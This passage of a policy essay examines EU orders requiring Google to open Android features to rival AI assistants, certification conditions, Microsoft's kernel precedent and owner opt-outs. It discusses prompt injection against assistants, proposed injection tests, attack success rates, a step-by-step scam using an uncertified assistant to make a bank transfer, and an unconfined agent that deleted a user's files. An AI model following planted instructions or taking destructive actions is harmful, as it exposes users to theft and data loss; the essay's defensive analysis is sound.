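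D also depends on the kind of duty. A vendor that only has to offer, document and repair a sandbox gains little power, since a rival that dislikes the sandbox can use another one. If vendors choose every agent's starting limits, rivals have to ask them for more access. If the operating system also blocks unconfined agents, a rival whose request fails has no alternative on that system.

Google's record is a reason to take the risk seriously. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1bn for abuses that included pre-installation agreements for Android phones. Three weeks later, the European Commission imposed further penalties, including €460m for self-preferencing on Google Search (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Neither case was about misusing a security rule, but both suggest that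 Google will use control of a platform to help its other products.

### What Google has to open on Android

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts duties on "gatekeepers", the large platform companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies free access to the operating system features that its own services use. It may take measures to protect the system's integrity if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* lists the covered systems as Android, iOS, iPadOS and Windows, which leaves out macOS.

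On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified what Article 6(7) requires of Google for AI assistants. Google must open 11 features, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The order concerns access rather than the limits a confinement duty would set, but both require someone to decide which agents may go beyond the ordinary app sandbox.

| Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | May Google require certification? |
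|---|---|---|
| Home-button press | Open over the current app and use what is on the screen | No |
| Wake word | Start when the user says a phrase, even with the display off | No |
| Ambient data | Receive live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Google's on-device models | Use the AI models already on the phone as Google's services do | No |
| Its own on-device models | Install and run them with the same access to hardware | No |
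| Background running | Keep working while the user does something else | No |
| Apps' stored data | Search, in one place, data that apps have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unasked, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Structured actions | Use functions that apps publish, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate an app in a separate virtual window | Yes |
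| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |

Google must comply by 1 August 2027, or by the release of Android 18 if that is earlier. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. It must give rivals free access that works as well as its own on phones from every manufacturer. It may not reserve that access for the user's default assistant. When Gemini gets a new function within one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time. Users still have to consent to each assistant's access.

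Google may set eligibility conditions on privacy, security and integrity for the five features in the lower part of the table. It must publish a draft by 1 February 2027 and the final terms by 1 May, when applications open. A developer can apply to Google or to an approved independent certifier, and the assessment must finish within four weeks. A developer who applies on 1 May should therefore have an answer by 29 May, about two months before the features must be ready.

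Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant from these five features, but only if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, notes that the order also lets users opt out of certification for a particular service on their own phone, which would let an uncertified assistant use even the restricted features there.

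### The appeal

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the Android decision in full or in part (case T-639/26, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation). Google has also challenged a separate order to share search data with rivals, issued on the same day in July as the Android decision. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) describes both challenges.

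Google has also asked the court for interim measures, but apparently only against the search order. *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026) reports that a Google spokesperson linked the request to Article 6(11), the provision on search data. An appeal does not by itself suspend an EU decision, so Google still has to publish its draft conditions by February.

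Google says it is appealing the EU orders because they would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

### Google's warnings

Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), two of Google's heads of Android security, give the fullest version of the security argument in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They warn that an attacker who plants instructions for an assistant can do far more damage if the assistant has deep access to the phone. They are right, and the risk applies to Gemini as much as to its rivals.

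They object most strongly to the rule on ambient data, which would let any app get that data without certification. They say this would give unvetted apps "continuous, hidden background access" to microphones and screens. "Hidden" looks like an exaggeration, because the Commission's terms hold rivals to the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google. But consent is weak protection, since few people read Android's old permission lists. Bologa adds that a user may understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation but be unable to judge whether it will keep the recording secure.

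The division between the two groups of features is also rather odd, because an uncertified assistant could receive the live contents of the screen but might need a certificate to dim the screen. The Commission rejected Google's request to restrict ambient data but left Google the option of asking again.

Kleidermacher and Liderman also complain that outside certifiers could admit an assistant "without any oversight by Google". But under the terms, Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certifications, though it does not make the final decision on each application. Google argues that it should, because it has the best information about attacks on Android phones. It may well have the best information, but it could share that with the certifiers.

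Twelve security experts signed Google's post, and at least four of them work for companies that test or certify products. Such companies would earn money from a certification scheme, probably more if Google did not control it, so self-interest alone does not explain their support for Google. However, the experts signed a call for closer consultation with security specialists, which does not mean they endorse every claim in the post.

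EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, argues that two EU laws conflict, because opening Android's deepest features under the Digital Markets Act contradicts the Cyber Resilience Act's principle of minimum necessary access. It also criticises the Commission for designing the measures around today's chat assistants without providing a way to revise access rights as assistants become autonomous agents. The briefing appeared in April, and the conditions that the Commission added in July address part of the second criticism.

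The first complaint has some force, because each additional company with deep access gives attackers another possible way in. But Article 6(7) requires equal access, and Google could achieve that by reducing Gemini's access. If screen automation is too dangerous for a certified rival, Google needs a good explanation of why it is safe for Gemini.

Apple has done something like this. It has kept its new version of Siri out of the EU for now and blames the Digital Markets Act. In the Android consultation, Apple accused the Commission of ignoring the risks of AI and wrote that applying the same measures to iPhones would be "fundamentally incompatible" with how it designs products. Europeans who would have liked the new Siri lose out because of the equal-access rule, and their loss belongs in D along with the harm from self-preferencing.

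### Why the Commission acted early

About 60% of Europe's mobile users have Android phones. The Commission is concerned that Google uses those phones to distribute Gemini while reserving for it the functions that make an assistant useful. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also considers ending this exclusive access essential to competition. Google disagrees that rivals are shut out, arguing in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants already have safe access to Android's capabilities and that phone makers help vet them. But under this arrangement a rival needs a deal with a phone maker, and many phone makers also have agreements with Google.

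Scott Morton (2026) gives the economic argument in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone loses the customer altogether. Each interaction can help a company improve its assistant, so a company with more users may end up with a better product and attract still more users, until the market "tips" and rivals can't catch up.

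Scott Morton sees a precedent in search. An American court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. Rivals got too few queries to improve their results. American and European authorities spent more than a decade on Google's conduct, largely without success, so she prefers to prevent an AI monopoly from forming.

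The weakest part of the argument is the prediction that the market will tip. Scott Morton accepts that AI services may face even stronger competition today than search did when Google signed its first exclusive contracts. Google reports that tens of millions of people a day use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android inside ordinary app sandboxes. These apps have evidently attracted users without deep access, but people may want more from an assistant once it can book a taxi or answer a message in another app.

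She also thinks the privacy defence no longer holds, because users are asking for assistants that read their email and because a vendor can set standards for the companies that want access. The first reason is weak, because a person who wants an assistant to read their email has not agreed to let a stranger's email take control of the assistant. Standards are a better answer, provided that the vendor cannot write them to suit itself.

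### Conditions that nobody can test

Under the Android order, an assistant may have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The competition-law scholar Alba Ribera Martínez points out in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) that the Commission cannot measure this. It can check whether a documented function works the same for rivals as for Gemini, but whether an assistant is "adequately" hardened depends on who is judging. Another condition is "advanced reasoning capabilities", which have little to do with safety. A simple assistant that can only move calendar entries might be safer than a more capable one.

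The five restricted features are also nearly the same ones that matter most to competition, because they let an assistant learn what the user needs and act on it. Ribera Martínez concludes that a rival cannot match Gemini where Gemini is most attractive until it passes a test on terms Google wrote. Google also appoints the body that hears appeals. She notes that the order does not specify how strong the evidence for a suspension must be, while Google's existing system for disabling harmful apps has a record of false alarms.

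The Commission was much stricter with Apple in March 2025, when it ordered Apple to open iPhone features to other companies' headphones, watches and similar devices. It ruled that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over which companies benefit, and that distrust of outsiders was not enough to justify a restriction. Ribera Martínez calls the new approach a contradiction and suggests that the Commission may regard agents as riskier than connected devices. That would be reasonable, since an agent can act in its owner's name, for example by sending emails. But the extra risk only justifies screening assistants, and it doesn't follow that their largest competitor should do the screening.

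The final order also makes outside scrutiny harder than the April draft did. The draft required Google to supply publishable versions of its regular progress reports, but the order automatically requires one only for the final report on each feature. Ribera Martínez fears that the Commission will have to find problems by itself that rivals could have spotted sooner.

She has a similar concern about the wording. In several places, the draft named the programming interfaces that Google had to open, while the final version describes what a rival must be able to do. An outsider can easily test a named interface. But the broader wording should last longer, as the changes to Microsoft's MXC format suggest, and it needn't be vague if tests accompany it.

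Bologa proposes tests in which an assistant asked to rearrange a meeting would face a malicious invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a calendar permission that the user has withdrawn. The results would show which safeguards failed, but only the certifiers and the Commission would receive sensitive details. Google's own assistant would take the same tests wherever it had comparable abilities.

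The order already requires Google's services to meet the same eligibility conditions as their rivals, but this achieves little if a condition is vague, because Google can conclude that Gemini is adequately hardened. A vendor in Google's position might well prefer a vague condition for that reason. A numerical limit is harder to evade. If the order had capped the success rate of attacks at 2%, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed and Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed, based on their results in Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition.

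Certifiers could measure such a rate within the four weeks. If an assistant resists all of 300 independent attacks, its true failure rate on attacks of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Certifiers would have to keep changing the attacks, since developers could train an assistant to pass a fixed set. They would also need some protection from pressure by Google and by developers, because a certifier that depends on Google's approval may be too strict with Google's rivals, and one that competes for developers' fees may be too lenient.

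Even rules that are measurable and apply equally to everyone can favour the company that writes them. Google could require something that Gemini already does and that would take a rival a year to build. The consultation in February gives rivals and the Commission a chance to object to such terms before they take effect. If vendors were obliged to provide confinement, it would be safer for an outside body to write the tests and let the vendor propose changes.

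### The dispute over the Windows kernel

Microsoft faced a similar dispute over security software. Antivirus companies used to put part of their products in the Windows kernel, where they could monitor the whole system and malware could not easily switch them off. But when a program in the kernel fails, the whole computer usually crashes. In 2006 Microsoft decided to stop outside companies from modifying the kernel in 64-bit versions of Windows Vista. Symantec and McAfee protested that this would cripple their products just as Microsoft was starting to sell its own. After the European Commission raised concerns, Microsoft agreed to give security companies other ways to access the kernel.

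In December 2009 Microsoft made a broader promise, in a public undertaking on interoperability, to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products used and make them available to competing security products. The Commission welcomed the undertaking but did not make it legally binding, unlike Microsoft's commitment on browser choice, which it accepted the same day. Other companies could enforce the interoperability promises privately.

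On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file. The file made CrowdStrike's program in the Windows kernel look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and about 8.5 million computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. A Microsoft spokesperson told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company could not close off Windows as Apple had closed off macOS, because of an understanding it had reached with the European Commission. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security arrangements within competition law and had never raised this concern with it.

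Microsoft's explanation was partly right. The undertaking stopped it from using the easiest solution, which was to remove its competitors from the kernel and leave its own product there. But Microsoft could have complied without letting anybody into the kernel, by moving its own security product out and offering everyone the same interfaces from outside. That would have taken years of work and might have made its product less effective for a while, which is presumably why it hadn't done so.

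Microsoft has since moved in this direction. In 2025 it began to require its security partners to test their updates and release them gradually, and it gave some of them a private preview of a way to run their products outside the kernel. Competitors were wary from the start. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, warned in 2024 that the world would not be safer if only Microsoft could provide effective security. The undertaking's principle addresses that worry reasonably well, because Microsoft has a strong reason to make the new interfaces good if its own product has to use them too.

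The same approach would suit agents. If Copilot had to run in the same sandbox as Codex and Claude Code, any limit that made agents useless would hurt Microsoft as well. Windows currently compares well with Android on this point, because Microsoft confines its own agent more tightly than rival agents. Its Copilot Actions can run only in the agent workspace, whereas rival agents can use the ordinary desktop.

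The outage also exposes a weakness in certification. Microsoft had certified CrowdStrike's kernel program, but not the file that caused the crash, because it counted as data. An AI assistant's developer can likewise replace the model in its data centre without changing the certified app on the phone, so a certificate issued in May could be a poor guide to the assistant people are using in September. Retesting after every change would keep certificates accurate but delay rivals by up to four weeks each time, so Gemini would have to face the same delay. A short automated test for routine updates, with a full assessment once a year, might be a tolerable compromise.

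### Owners who want to take the risk

Fair treatment of rival companies doesn't settle what the owner of a device may do. A researcher may need to run an unconfined agent to study how it misbehaves. A hobbyist may have an old laptop with nothing on it worth protecting. Someone who can't use a keyboard may want an agent to operate the whole computer and may find every restriction an obstacle. People also modify open-source agents, and each modified copy is a new program that no company has certified.

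Certification suits individual developers badly. The Android conditions include policies for monitoring new AI vulnerabilities, which one person writing an assistant for their own use is unlikely to have. In *DMA* (2026), the Free Software Foundation Europe makes a related complaint about Google's plan to require every Android developer to register, pay a fee and reveal their identity before people can install their apps. It is especially concerned about developers who have deliberately stayed outside Google's system. Google said in November 2025 that experienced users would still be able to install unverified apps, through a process designed to help them resist pressure from scammers.

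The opt-out in the Android order protects such owners. It also limits Google's power over rivals, because a start-up that fails certification, or whose application is still under assessment, can ask users to make an exception. Probably few users would do so, but the option should make Google more careful about refusing an assistant without good reason.

### How a scammer would use the opt-out

Kleidermacher and Liderman call loopholes of this kind "a gift to scammers". For example, a caller claims to be from the victim's bank and reports a suspicious payment. He asks the victim to install a "security assistant", helps them through the opt-out and tells them to approve screen automation. The assistant opens the banking app in its virtual window and sets up a transfer while the caller keeps the victim talking. The bank may ask for a fingerprint, but a victim who believes the story will probably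 supply it.

Google's post cites $442bn in losses from scams in one year. That figure covers scams of every kind, so it can't be used to estimate how much an opt-out would add to losses. Criminals can already persuade people to install an app and give it control of the screen through Android's accessibility service. The opt-out would let them hide the taps from the victim.

Several precautions could make the trick harder without taking the choice away from owners.

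- **A waiting period.** The opt-out could take effect after a day, by which time many victims would have spoken to somebody else. An owner who really wants the assistant loses one day.
- **No opt-out during a call.** Google announced in 2025 that Android would stop users from granting accessibility access while on the phone to someone outside their contacts. The same rule could cover the opt-out.
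- **Protected apps.** Banking and password apps could stay closed to uncertified assistants unless the owner made a separate exception for each one.

Google might struggle to introduce the waiting period, since the order forbids unnecessarily cumbersome settings and additional friction. It would have to show that the delay was strictly necessary and proportionate. Rivals would have some reason to object, because Gemini would presumably be certified from the start, so its users would never have to wait. But a delay that applied only to uncertified assistants wouldn't affect certified rivals, and victims of a scam like this one could lose their savings. Bologa wants independent experts to test whether the order's safeguards can withstand this kind of abuse. They could do this before August 2027 by trying the scam on volunteers with dummy bank accounts.

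An override on a desktop computer would have to protect the user more than Android's does, because an Android user who opts out of certification still has the app sandbox. A desktop owner who wants an unconfined agent has to switch off the confinement itself, as Shumer did with Codex before he lost his files. The main danger there is accidental damage, and a waiting period would do little to prevent it, since the agent could delete everything just as easily a day later. An override that covered only the folders the owner named and expired at the end of the task would help more.
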